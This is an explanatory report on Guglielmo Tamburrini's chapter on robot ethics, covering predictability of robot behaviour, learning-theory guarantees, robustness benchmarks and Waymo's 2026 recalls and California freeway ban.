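# Guglielmo Tamburrini's "Robot ethics: a view from the philosophy of science"

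## What the chapter is and what question it asks

*Robot ethics: a view from the philosophy of science* (2009) is a book chapter by Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian philosopher of science. Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral problems of using present and future robots. Tamburrini argues that the study of robotics' methods and models has a distinctive role in this branch. For example, someone deciding whether a robot may work on a hospital ward needs to know what it is likely to do there, and a judge deciding who pays for an injury needs to know what the maker could have expected. Ethics also has to deal with cases where nobody can answer these questions.

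The chapter is on pages 11 to 22 of *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), a collection edited by the philosophers Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg. This report's summary of the chapter's thesis and plan is based on its abstract and keywords. The detailed arguments come from two of Tamburrini's earlier papers, *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), written with Dante Marino, and *Learning robots interacting with humans* (2008), written with Santoro and Marino.

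### Tamburrini, ETHICBOTS and the 2009 volume

Tamburrini earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 1987 and became professor of philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. From 2005 to 2008 he coordinated ETHICBOTS, which a biographical note from ISODARCO, a school on disarmament and conflict, describes as the first European Commission project on the ethics of robotics. He later joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts concerned with military robots.

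ETHICBOTS, short for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems", was a project the European Union funded as a "coordination action". Its job was to bring together people from artificial intelligence, robotics, anthropology, psychology and philosophy, run workshops and training, and warn European institutions early about ethical problems. According to CORDIS, the Union's database of the research it funds, the group set out to study three ways of joining people to artificial systems: dealing with software agents, sharing surroundings with robots, and carrying bionic devices in the body. Tamburrini's chapter falls under the second.

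The project's stated aim was to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding responsible work. Some of that attitude remains in the 2006 paper, where Marino and Tamburrini ask what would "license a sensible use" of learning robots in homes and offices. They assume that some uses will turn out to be acceptable.

The 2009 volume grew partly out of the project's meetings. Capurro notes in his chapter, also called *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), that he discussed its ideas at several of them, and he thanks Tamburrini and Nagenborg among others. Five of the book's contributors (Capurro, Nagenborg, Tamburrini, Jutta Weber and Edoardo Datteri) also worked together on a project report, *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (2008). The book also has contributors from outside that group, and its chapters include ones on robots in war,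 emotional machines and health care, the last by Datteri and Tamburrini.

### Robots in and out of the factory

Capurro takes his definition of a robot from a 2001 German study, which defines robots as machines that sense and move and that extend the human ability to move. They consist of mechanical and electronic parts, sensors and a computer that controls them. The sensing matters most for what follows, because it makes a robot's behaviour depend partly on its surroundings.

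An industrial robot works in a factory, in surroundings that engineers have arranged to suit it, and usually at a distance from the workers. A service robot works outside the factory, for example in a home, a hospital or a street, and a personal robot is a service robot that serves individuals. A learning robot's behaviour depends partly on rules it has extracted from data or experience. These categories overlap. Marino and Tamburrini expected robots in homes and offices to need learning, because such places vary too much for a programmer to write every rule beforehand. The difficulty is that the robots working closest to untrained people would then follow some rules that no programmer wrote.

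### What entitles a maker to say "this robot will do X"?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what justifies claims to it. When applied to robots, it mostly concerns the question in the heading above.

Suppose a manufacturer states in the manual that its robot will stop when a person steps into its path. Even if this is true, it may be a lucky guess, and a buyer would want to know what supports it. The engineers may have calculated the stopping distance from the robot's weight, its brakes and the grip of its wheels, which requires an assumption about the floor. Or they may have run a thousand trials in a test apartment and seen the robot stop every time. How well that supports the claim depends on how closely the apartment resembles the buyer's home. In both cases the manufacturer has a reason for the claim, but the reason depends on an assumption that might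 be false.

Marino and Tamburrini also begin from the robot's manual. They write that one would like to find in it a statement that the robot is "guaranteed to behave so-and-so if normal operational conditions are fulfilled". They worry that the makers of learning robots may be unable to give this guarantee, which has two weak points. First, somebody has to spell out what normal conditions are, and real homes contain rugs, pets and guests. Second, somebody has to establish that the robot will behave as stated under those conditions. With an ordinary machine, an engineer can do this by tracing the behaviour through the design. A learning robot's behaviour depends partly on rules that it drew from examples, so the engineer has to judge whether those rules will hold in cases that the examples did not include.

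Philosophers call this kind of shortfall an epistemic limitation, meaning a limit on what designers, makers or users can know about a robot's future behaviour. More work, such as another month of trials, can overcome some of these limits, but others are harder to overcome. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini argue that learning succeeds only with the help of background hypotheses, and that these remain conjectures.

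Tamburrini's keywords for the chapter include both the prediction and the explanation of robotic behaviours. Predictions help people decide whether to use a robot before it goes into use, while explanations help an investigator understand why it did something, such as turn left, after the fact. Either is possible without the other. For example, a long record of trials may support a prediction that a robot will almost never hit anyone, but not explain why it hit someone once. Tamburrini continued this theme in *The real and imagined lives of robotic technologies* (2010), a conference lecture in Karlsruhe, where he added control to prediction and explanation.

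### Why an ethical question turns on what someone could foresee

In the chapter's abstract Tamburrini names the issues that robot ethics has to cover:

- the protection and promotion of human autonomy
- moral responsibility and legal liability
- privacy
- fair access to technological resources
- social and cultural discrimination
- the ethical side of personhood and agency, which includes whether a machine could ever count as a person or as an agent in its own right

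Who is liable to pay when a household robot injures someone? For example, a robot carrying cups from the kitchen to the living room might run into a visitor who steps into the hallway, and she might break her wrist.

Suppose that the maker's engineers had seen the robot brake late on polished floors and had left this out of the manual. Most people would send the bill to the maker. Now suppose instead that the manual warned against polished floors, and the owner waxed the hallway and ran the robot anyway. The owner had the information and ignored it, so the bill goes to the owner. Finally, suppose that the robot had learned over several months that the hallway is usually empty in the afternoon, and had begun to take it faster. The maker has never seen this hallway. The owner has never seen the rule and had no way of reading it off the machine. The injury is the same each time. The difference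 lies in what somebody was in a position to foresee, and in the last version it is hard to name anyone who could have foreseen this particular collision. (Some philosophers conclude that nobody can rightly answer for such harm. Marino and Tamburrini disagree.)

Even there, foresight is a matter of degree. The maker could not have known about this hallway, but it surely knew that it was selling a machine that changes its habits. Whether that general knowledge is enough to make the maker answerable is a moral and legal question, but answering it depends on an epistemological one about what the maker knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort.

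Even a law that makes manufacturers pay for every injury, foreseeable or not, depends on predictions about robots. One could object that such a law would compensate the visitor without any philosophy, and Marino and Tamburrini accept much of this objection. They point out that courts have long dealt with cases in which no one is clearly to blame and the chain of causes is unclear, such as damage by children or employees. But to write the rule well, legislators must estimate what injuries these robots will cause and how much of this a society can bear, and then decide how to distribute the compensation. Their estimates are subject to the same limits as the maker's predictions.

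The connection is weaker for other items on the list. Whether a poor family can get a care robot depends far more on prices and public budgets than on a theory of prediction. Tamburrini applies his analysis to autonomy and responsibility, where it is most relevant.

### A different project: robots that reason about right and wrong

To many people "robot ethics" suggests something else, namely building robots that behave ethically because they can reason about ethics. The chapter printed just before Tamburrini's deals with this directly. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, separates three things the phrase might mean: the ethical systems that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. (Asaro (2006) had published an earlier version in the same journal issue as Marino and Tamburrini's paper.)

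Asaro places robots on a continuum. At the low end is a machine that makes morally significant choices without understanding that they are, such as a hospital device that decides who gets the last dose of a drug. Further along is a machine with built-in ethical principles, and beyond it one that can learn new ethical lessons. At the far end is a full moral agent, which has rights and is responsible for what it does. This might require consciousness or the ability to feel pain. Asaro gives the example of a medicine-dispensing robot that could benefit from some ethical reasoning. It can ordinarily serve patients in the order they arrive, but when supplies run low in an epidemic, the hospital may want it to weigh one patient's need against another's.

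Asaro is skeptical of moral machines and warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then dodge responsibility for what they do through them. He wants robot ethics first of all to prevent harm, and he recommends starting with legal liability. Tamburrini holds similar views on these points, but Asaro's remarks on automated driving show where they differ. Asaro considers such a system morally simple, because no one should come to harm if the engineers have designed it properly for its job and its roads, and it then "acts according to its design". He then moves on to the moral dilemmas. Tamburrini sees a problem with the condition itself, since someone has to establish that the car will act according to its design on roads its designers have not seen.

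The problem would remain even if the robot were good at moral reasoning. Suppose the hospital buys the dispensing robot, with a policy of serving the sickest patient first. The staff can debate whether the policy is just, but they also need to know whether the robot will follow it when half the fields in a patient's record are blank. "This robot will give the drug to the patient who needs it most" is a prediction, and it needs support like any other. Asaro accepts a similar point when he writes that the designers of a robot that learns ethical rules would still be responsible for how well the learning works.

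The volume as a whole has the same emphasis. According to the publisher's description of Capurro and Nagenborg's book, the questions that human-robot interaction raises now are "theoretically less ambitious, but practically more important" than the possibility of moral machines. Capurro later complained, in *The Quest for Roboethics*, that people still confuse thinking ethically about robots with trying to make robots think ethically. Tamburrini does the first in his chapter, although he includes personhood and agency among his topics.

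### Two kinds of model, two ethical issues

A model here is a simplified description that lets someone work out how a robot should behave. Tamburrini examines two kinds, one for each weak point in the manual's guarantee.

Models of robot-environment interaction describe the machine together with its surroundings, including the floor, obstacles and people. Makers rely on them to state the conditions under which a robot will do its job. Models of learning robots describe how a machine gets from examples to a general rule, and when that rule is likely to be right about new cases. The maker of a learning robot for the home needs both kinds of model, and an error in either can make its predictions about the robot wrong.

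The first of the two issues is autonomy, by which Tamburrini means people's capacity to run their own lives. Roboticists use the word differently, calling a machine autonomous when it can carry out a task without constant human guidance. A robot's autonomy can support its user's or undermine it. Marino and Tamburrini ask whether learning robots could help people to live independently, and one can imagine a robot that fetches and lifts things for someone who would otherwise have to move into a care home. They also point out that an artificial agent may guess what its user wants when the user cannot say. That might be convenient, but it might also be the start of the machine running the household. The user can hardly make an informed choice about this if nobody can tell her what the robot will do after a year in her home.

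The second issue is responsibility, which Marino and Tamburrini call retrospective when it concerns harm already done, such as the injury to the visitor's wrist. Prospective responsibility is the duty to prevent harm or prepare for it, and people have it well before any accident. A maker drafting the manual already has this duty, and cannot honestly promise anything about the robot without first stating the conditions under which the promise holds.

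## Stating the conditions under which a robot behaves as predicted

A robot's operating conditions are the surroundings and uses in which its maker expects a prediction about it to hold. The maker has to state them because a robot acts on what it senses. A mobile robot measures the distance to the nearest object, computes a movement, carries it out, and measures again from its new position. To predict where it will be in ten seconds, an engineer has to know, or assume, what it will meet on the way. The prediction that a robot will stop for people therefore depends partly on assumptions about the people, floors and lighting it will encounter.

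A disturbing factor is anything in the surroundings that makes a robot depart from its predicted behaviour, such as low sun that blinds a camera. It can be as ordinary as a round obstacle. In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) describes a robot that travels from one place to another past obstacles its designers did not model, and writes that its behaviour is almost impossible to predict when the obstacles are round. The robot may choose the wrong response to an obstacle, move badly while avoiding it, or fail to carry out its planned movement. Software testing removes some of these errors, but in her view nobody can tell which features of a real environment the model leaves out until the robot is in it.

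Even if the maker listed every disturbing factor in the manual and excluded them all, nobody could know that the list was complete. It would include only factors that somebody had met or thought of, and a thousand uneventful trials would show only that nothing else turned up in those trials. The maker could add a final clause, "provided that nothing else interferes", which philosophers call a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. But this would make the guarantee nearly worthless to the buyer, because whenever the robot failed to stop, the maker could answer that something must have interfered.

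### Idealise, then rearrange the room

Engineers often begin by describing an idealised setting in which the robot behaves in the regular way they want, for example a room with a level floor, even light and stationary obstacles. From this description they can derive that the robot will stop in time. They then alter the real setting until it resembles the description, for example by levelling the floor, covering the windows and keeping people out.

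The first step is easier than it may seem, because of a result in logic. In logic, a model of a set of statements is a structure, real or invented, in which all the statements are true. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of statements in standard (first-order) logic has a model. Suppose an engineer writes down that the floor is dry, that nothing moves except the robot, and that the robot always stops within 30 centimetres of braking. If these statements do not contradict one another, they are all true in some structure, though it may consist only of numbers. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a given living room is such a structure, and a room with a toddler moving about in it is not one.

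Checking for consistency is still useful because it can reveal conflicting requirements before the robot is built. For example, a robot cannot both stay half a metre from people at all times and put a cup into someone's hand. But a consistent description may still not fit the living room. Evidence that it fits has to come from the second step, which means inspecting the room, changing it and then keeping it that way.

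### An illustration: stopping on a wet floor

The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. A household robot is moving at speed v when it brakes, and the grip of its wheels limits how hard it can brake. Friction slows it at a rate of μg, where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures the grip between wheel and floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A body that slows at a steady rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the stopping distance is

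d = v²/(2μg).

At 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, the robot stops in about 0.09 m on a dry floor with μ = 0.6. On a wet floor with μ = 0.1, it needs 0.51 m. If the maker has programmed it to brake when a person is 0.3 m away, it stops with about 0.2 m to spare on the dry floor. On the wet floor, the same robot running the same program hits the person while still moving at about 0.64 m/s.

The maker would do better to state the condition as a minimum value of μ than as a list of spills. Solving the formula for μ shows that the margin holds whenever μ is at least 0.17. This condition covers water, soap, wax and any other slippery substance, including ones that nobody thought of.

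However, the formula covers only conditions that affect grip. It holds only if the robot brakes at once, the floor is level and the person does not step forward. A quarter-second delay between sensing the person and braking adds 25 centimetres, and then even the dry floor is not good enough. Also, very few owners can measure the μ of their kitchen floor.

### Why factories can do this and homes mostly can't

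Factories carry out the second step by separating robots from people. Traditional industrial robots worked behind barriers, as Siciliano and Tamburrini (2019) explain in *Ethics and robotics in the fourth industrial revolution*. With a barrier in place, engineers don't have to predict what people near the robot will do. The factory's owner also controls the floor, the light and the position of each part, and can pay someone to keep them as they are.

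Even so, separation sometimes fails. For instance, a fence usually has a gate, and somebody has to go through it to repair the robot. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini note in *Learning robots interacting with humans* that a significant number of accidents have involved robots in factories and plants.

Keeping a robot behind a fence defeats its purpose at home, where it may need to help someone out of a chair. An alternative is a robot that keeps its distance and steers around everybody. Santoro and colleagues call this an unsociable robot and point out that its rule is much easier to state than to implement. The robot has to react in real time while planning movements that may involve many joints at once. Most homes are cluttered, and Santoro and colleagues write that the reliability of the known methods usually "declines sharply" as clutter increases.

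On city streets, driverless cars can be kept apart from people only to a small extent and for short periods. Under new Californian rules, according to Automotive Fleet, local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside has to leave. This helps when an official knows about the emergency and draws the boundary in time. But a city cannot keep pedestrians, cyclists and road crews off its streets so that driverless taxis can operate.

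### Making contact harmless

One reply is to rely less on predicting the robot's path. If a robot is slow, light and soft enough, people near it can be fairly safe even when nobody knows where it will go next. Siciliano and Tamburrini suggest borrowing criteria from the car industry for measuring how badly a crash injures the people inside. Engineers could limit a robot's speed and acceleration based on the severity of a blow to the skull, for example, although they would first have to adapt the criteria. Siciliano and Tamburrini also describe collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people. Typical designs are light and padded, have no sharp edges, and use force sensors and a touch-sensitive "skin" to detect contact.

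This is an improvement because it replaces a prediction about a whole household with one about a single collision. Slowing down is also effective because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

But some jobs, such as lifting a patient out of bed, require a lot of force, and in 2019 Siciliano and Tamburrini considered the conflict between safety and the traditional goals of speed and accuracy still unsolved. The limits also depend on assumptions about the surroundings. A nudge that a factory worker would barely notice could send a frail person down the stairs, and a gentle robot may be carrying a pan of boiling soup. This reply is hardly available for cars, which are heavy enough to kill at most useful speeds.

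### Finding out in the field

Schiaffonati gives a different reply. She thinks that designers of robots for open settings face severe uncertainty, meaning gaps in knowledge that are hard to express even as probabilities. Her main example is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak and maps the victims' locations for rescuers. One configuration of the team is very slow but has long-range sensors and communication, while the other is faster but has a shorter range for both. Schiaffonati argues that nobody can currently tell which configuration the rescuers should send before the robots are in the building, because no framework exists for predicting it.

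Trials in fifty mock buildings would probably produce a decent rule of thumb, but it would apply to the damaged building only if that building resembled the mock ones. Schiaffonati says designers find it very hard to foresee a robot's performance even in settings slightly different from those they tested it in. Simulation has the same weakness, since it is often unclear why a simulated result should hold in the real world.

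She therefore proposes what she calls explorative experiments, in which designers test whether a machine does its job in a setting they only partly control, and use what they learn to improve it. In a conventional controlled experiment, by contrast, scientists choose which factors to vary and hold the others fixed. Designers running an explorative experiment introduce the machine gradually. The rescue robots might first search small buildings without victims, and then larger ones with victims, while an operator watches and can press a stop button. Schiaffonati takes these precautions from a list of sixteen conditions for experimental technologies by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel.

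A maker that works this way has to promise less. It can say that the robot has worked in forty homes and that its engineers are monitoring the next forty, which is a more honest claim than "it will work in yours". Schiaffonati acknowledges several drawbacks. The designers are often also the testers, so the experimenters may not be independent. The people around the robot become experimental subjects, and gas-leak victims cannot give informed consent. She suggests putting lights and sounds on the robots so that victims notice them, and involving former victims in planning the experiments.

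Introducing a robot gradually also reveals an unforeseen disturbing factor only after the robot has encountered it. This is tolerable when the first encounter does little damage, as in an empty building, but more worrying on a freeway.

### Driverless cars and the closed freeway

Makers of driverless cars have to tell regulators the conditions in which their cars are designed to operate, which the industry calls the "operational design domain". In California, these include the area, types of road, speeds and weather. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, declares a very wide domain. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, but does not mention construction zones. Waymo adds that it has designed its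 cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if they encounter conditions outside their domain. To do this, a car has to recognise that it has encountered such conditions.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft of new rules, asks makers to identify the conditions in which their cars cannot operate reliably. It gives an open-ended list, "including but not limited to" snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones.

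Waymo has had to add to its own list of conditions after experience on the road. In April 2026 one of its cars, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo responded the same day by excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It did not yet have a final repair, but narrowing the conditions made its prediction about the cars' behavior less likely to fail.

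Construction zones proved harder for Waymo's cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes thirteen entries into freeway construction zones that spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps, and in May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. Waymo said the defect arose because the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software so that the cars would recognise such zones better and slow down in them, and began to resume freeway service on June 25.

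On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Its cars kept driving on city streets in California.

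The three cars near Burlingame were on a type of road that Waymo had included in its declared conditions, so their failure is evidence against the declaration itself. It is weaker evidence that no list of disturbing factors can be known to be complete, because construction zones were already on the regulators' list and Waymo had tried to fix the problem. The difficulty was that "construction zone" covers an enormous number of arrangements of cones, signs, lights and vehicles, and a car has to recognise whichever one it meets.

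California could not make its freeways resemble Waymo's idealised setting, because freeways need roadworks, so it removed them from the operating conditions. One practical advantage of declaring a domain is that the regulator could withdraw the part that had failed and leave the rest in service. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and this may well be true of its driving overall even if the cars still handle closed lanes badly.

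Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed that month. The one for closed freeway lanes still had no remedy when Waymo announced it. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. That situation would be hard to anticipate in a manual. Federal investigators are also examining an earlier software update meant to make Waymo's cars wait for school buses stopped with their red lights on. Most of the school bus violations came after Waymo announced that the update was in place.

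## Judging the test results of a robot that learns

Designers often let a robot learn when they cannot describe its surroundings in advance. They give it examples and a procedure for finding regularities in them. A kitchen robot, for instance, might get two thousand photographs of objects, each labelled "safe to grip" or "unsafe", and search for a rule that also labels new objects correctly. The maker must then judge from test results whether that rule is good enough. Tamburrini brings models of learning robots into robot ethics, and these models are relevant to that judgement.

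### Why examples are not enough

Suppose the robot has to learn how hard to grip a mug from the mug's weight. It has five examples, and a straight line fits them fairly well. A wavy curve can pass through all five points exactly, and so can infinitely many other curves. These rules give different grip strengths for a sixth mug, and the five examples are not enough to determine which rule is right. The robot needs some basis for choosing that does not come from the data, such as a preference for simpler rules.

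Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini also compare a line with a curve in *Learning robots interacting with humans*. They note that a line takes two numbers to specify and a curve generally takes more, and that each extra number increases the computation needed to find the best rule.

A robot with no preferences among possible rules would learn nothing about new cases. If it describes each object by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the object is hot and whether it is made of glass, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Even if the robot has seen the correct label for 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 could have either label, so about 16.8 million rules fit everything it has seen. For each of those 24 combinations, exactly half of these rules give the label "safe".

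The preference for simpler rules is a background hypothesis, an assumption that learning needs in order to succeed but that the training data cannot prove. It can be false. For example, a paper cup collapses above a certain force, so a robot using a straight-line rule that works for mugs will crush it. Santoro and colleagues find that reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error from rewards, also works only if certain assumptions about the surroundings are correct.

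### What a good test score supports

Marino and Tamburrini's 2006 argument starts from ordinary practice in supervised learning, in which a robot learns from examples that come with the right answer. Engineers divide the examples into a training set, from which the robot extracts its rule, and a test set, which they use to try the rule on examples the robot has not used. If the robot does at least as well on the test set as on the training set, the engineers take this as evidence that it will do well on all the cases nobody has looked at.

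Marino and Tamburrini reply that the robot may still do badly on those cases because of overfitting. A rule overfits when it matches the available examples at least as well as some rival rule but does worse on the full range of cases. The wavy curve through the five mugs probably does this. To show that the problem is common, they quote Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) on a study of ID3. This method learns decision trees, which are sequences of questions that lead to an answer. The study used five tasks with noisy data, and on most of them overfitting cut the trees' accuracy by 10–25%. ID3 is an old method, so this figure doesn't show how much today's robots overfit.

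A test set is the usual remedy for overfitting, because a rule that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones. Marino and Tamburrini say that a robot can overfit the test data too. This can happen when engineers use the same test cases to choose among many versions of a robot. If they try 1,000 versions on the same 20 yes-or-no cases, and every version is guessing at random, about six will get at least 16 cases right. The engineers may then sell one of these as an "80% accurate" robot. They can avoid this mistake by testing the final version once, on fresh cases.

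Fresh cases do not help if they have the same gaps as the old ones. If the engineers took all their photographs in daylight, the robot can score 99% on both the training and test sets and still fail in the evening. The argument therefore depends heavily on another background hypothesis, that the training and test examples are representative of the cases the robot will meet. Engineers can gather evidence for it by photographing more kitchens at more times of day, but then they have to assume that those kitchens are representative of the rest.

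Here the engineers face the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, for example from many past sunrises to tomorrow's. Logic does not guarantee that such inferences are correct, and justifying them by their past success is itself an inductive argument. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that the hypothesis of representative examples seems as hard to justify as the inductive conclusions of human learners and scientists.

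### PAC learning and its guarantee

The best-known attempt to give the maker a firmer, mathematical guarantee is the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) defines it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Let D be a probability distribution over cases, which describes how often each case turns up. Let f be the correct rule and h the rule that the robot arrives at. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree about a case drawn at random from D. A method PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every f in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it produces with probability at least 1 − δ a rule whose error is at most ε. Researchers usually also require that the number of examples and the computing time stay manageable as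 the problem grows.

The definition allows for some error (ε) because very rare cases may not appear among the examples, and for some chance of failure (δ) because the robot may get an unlucky sample.

The simplest result concerns a robot that chooses from a finite set H of rules. Assume that the correct rule is in H and that the robot always picks a rule that fits all m of its examples. A bad rule, with an error above ε, fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no greater than δ if

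m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If twenty yes-or-no choices specify a rule, H contains 2^20 rules, or about a million. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,686 examples suffice, so the robot's two thousand photographs would be enough. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples. The formula is much less helpful for large neural networks. A network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, which would need about 1.1 trillion examples. Such networks often do well with far fewer, but the maker then needs a reason other than this bound to be confident in them.

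Because the result holds for any distribution D, Marino and Tamburrini say that PAC learning spares engineers from having to select suitable examples. But the examples must still come from the same distribution as the cases the robot will later handle. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The photographs would have to be a random sample of what the robot will meet in the buyer's kitchen, so PAC learning still relies on another form of the assumption that the examples are representative.

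The bound also limits only how often the robot errs, so, as Marino and Tamburrini point out, the rare errors could still be disastrous. A robot that misjudges one object in a hundred may leave a clean spoon in the sink or hand a toddler a knife, and each counts as one error.

Engineers can sometimes rule out the more dangerous kind of error. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, consider learners that must avoid false positives, such as labelling an unsafe object "safe". Servedio describes a method that can do this. It starts with a rule that requires every feature and its opposite, so it labels nothing safe. With each example of a safe object, it drops the requirements that the object fails to meet. If the examples are labelled correctly and the true rule is a list of required features, the method never drops any of those features, because every safe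 object has them all. The robot may then refuse some clean spoons, but it will not label an unsafe object "safe".

### Are some simple rules unlearnable?

Another reason for caution, Marino and Tamburrini write, is that some logically simple classes of rules are "provably not PAC-learnable". Their example is the class of rules that join two lists of conditions with "or". Such a rule might make a household robot slow down if the floor is wet and a person is near, or if the room is dark and the robot is carrying something.

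They cite Pitt and Valiant, whose theorem is narrower than this. It depends on the conjecture that RP ≠ NP, which roughly means that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also applies only to a learner that must give its answer in the same form, as two lists joined by "or".

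In the same paper, Pitt and Valiant show that the class becomes learnable if the answer can take another form. The household robot's rule is equivalent to slowing down when all four of these conditions hold: the floor is wet or the room is dark; the floor is wet or the robot is carrying something; a person is near or the room is dark; and a person is near or the robot is carrying something. A learner can treat each "or" pair as a single feature and then use the method that starts with the strictest rule. This form requires more examples. With 20 features and the same ε and δ as before, the bound is about 4,700 examples for rules made of two lists and about 111,000 for rules made of pairs. But a computer can quickly find a rule made of pairs that fits the examples, while finding one made of two lists may take impractically long.

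Other classes of rules are hard to learn in any form. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* helped to establish this, using assumptions like those behind modern encryption. So the general point about unlearnable rules still holds, but it needs a different example.

Marino and Tamburrini also object that the theory unrealistically assumes error-free examples. The basic model does assume this, but Servedio describes variants that allow for wrong labels, or for problems where no rule is perfect. These variants usually need more data. For the million rules above, about 88,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every rule's error rate on the examples is within one percentage point of its true rate. The examples must still come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

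### Three thousand trials without a failure

A maker can also set aside the theory of learning and test the finished robot. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. The maker can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This is the PAC bound with only one rule in H, which gives 2,996 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the upper limit on the failure rate, so a thousand trials in a test apartment without a failure support a claim, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%.

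Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is low enough depends on the scale of use. If 10,000 robots each pass a person 50 times a day, that rate means 500 failures a day.

It is also hard to make trials independent. A maker might run 30 trials in each of 100 kitchens. If something about the kitchen, such as a glass door, determines whether the robot fails, the maker has in effect run only 100 trials and can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of kitchens cause trouble. The result also applies only to the conditions and robot tested, and a robot that keeps learning in the buyer's home gradually becomes different from the one that passed.

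### Robot models under changed conditions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, measured how well good scores hold up when conditions change. They tested seven vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm. The models attempted 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark, first in ordinary conditions and then with one of 22 disturbances at a time, each at three strengths. The disturbances included a partly blocked camera, a delay between command and movement, and competing text in the instruction. Across 93,800 runs, the models succeeded 79–97% of the time in ordinary conditions and 40–63% with disturbances.

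The models' scores in ordinary conditions did not reliably show how they would compare under disturbance. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% in ordinary conditions, but 57% and 50% respectively with disturbances. Even the mildest form of competing text cut the success rates of two of the seven models almost to zero, while the other five kept roughly 60–73% of their ordinary success rate.

An earlier study, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what such models learn in place of the intended rule. Changing the arm's starting position cut the success rate of one model, π0, from 94.2% to 6.6%. Changing the background cut that of another, OpenVLA-OFT, only from 97.1% to 92.4%. With the instructions deleted, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the researchers changed the object named in an instruction, say from alphabet soup to tomato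 sauce, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

The rules "do what the instruction says" and "do what usually works in this scene" both fit the standard examples on those tasks, so nobody could tell from a high score on the standard test which one a model had learned. But ignoring the instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA-OFT was also one of the two models whose scores Chen and colleagues brought almost to zero by adding competing text.

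These results come from simulations with disturbances the researchers chose, so the averages do not predict how often a robot would fail in a home. Models may also be getting better at handling disturbances. According to *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs. Without extra training on the LIBERO-Plus variations, it succeeded in 80.03% of 10,030 of them, so it still failed in about one in five.

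### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars provide much better evidence about reliability in the real world. Waymo, whose cars rely heavily on machine learning, has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The company used the crash reports that federal rules require it to file. It gave more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most and adjusted the human figure for injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

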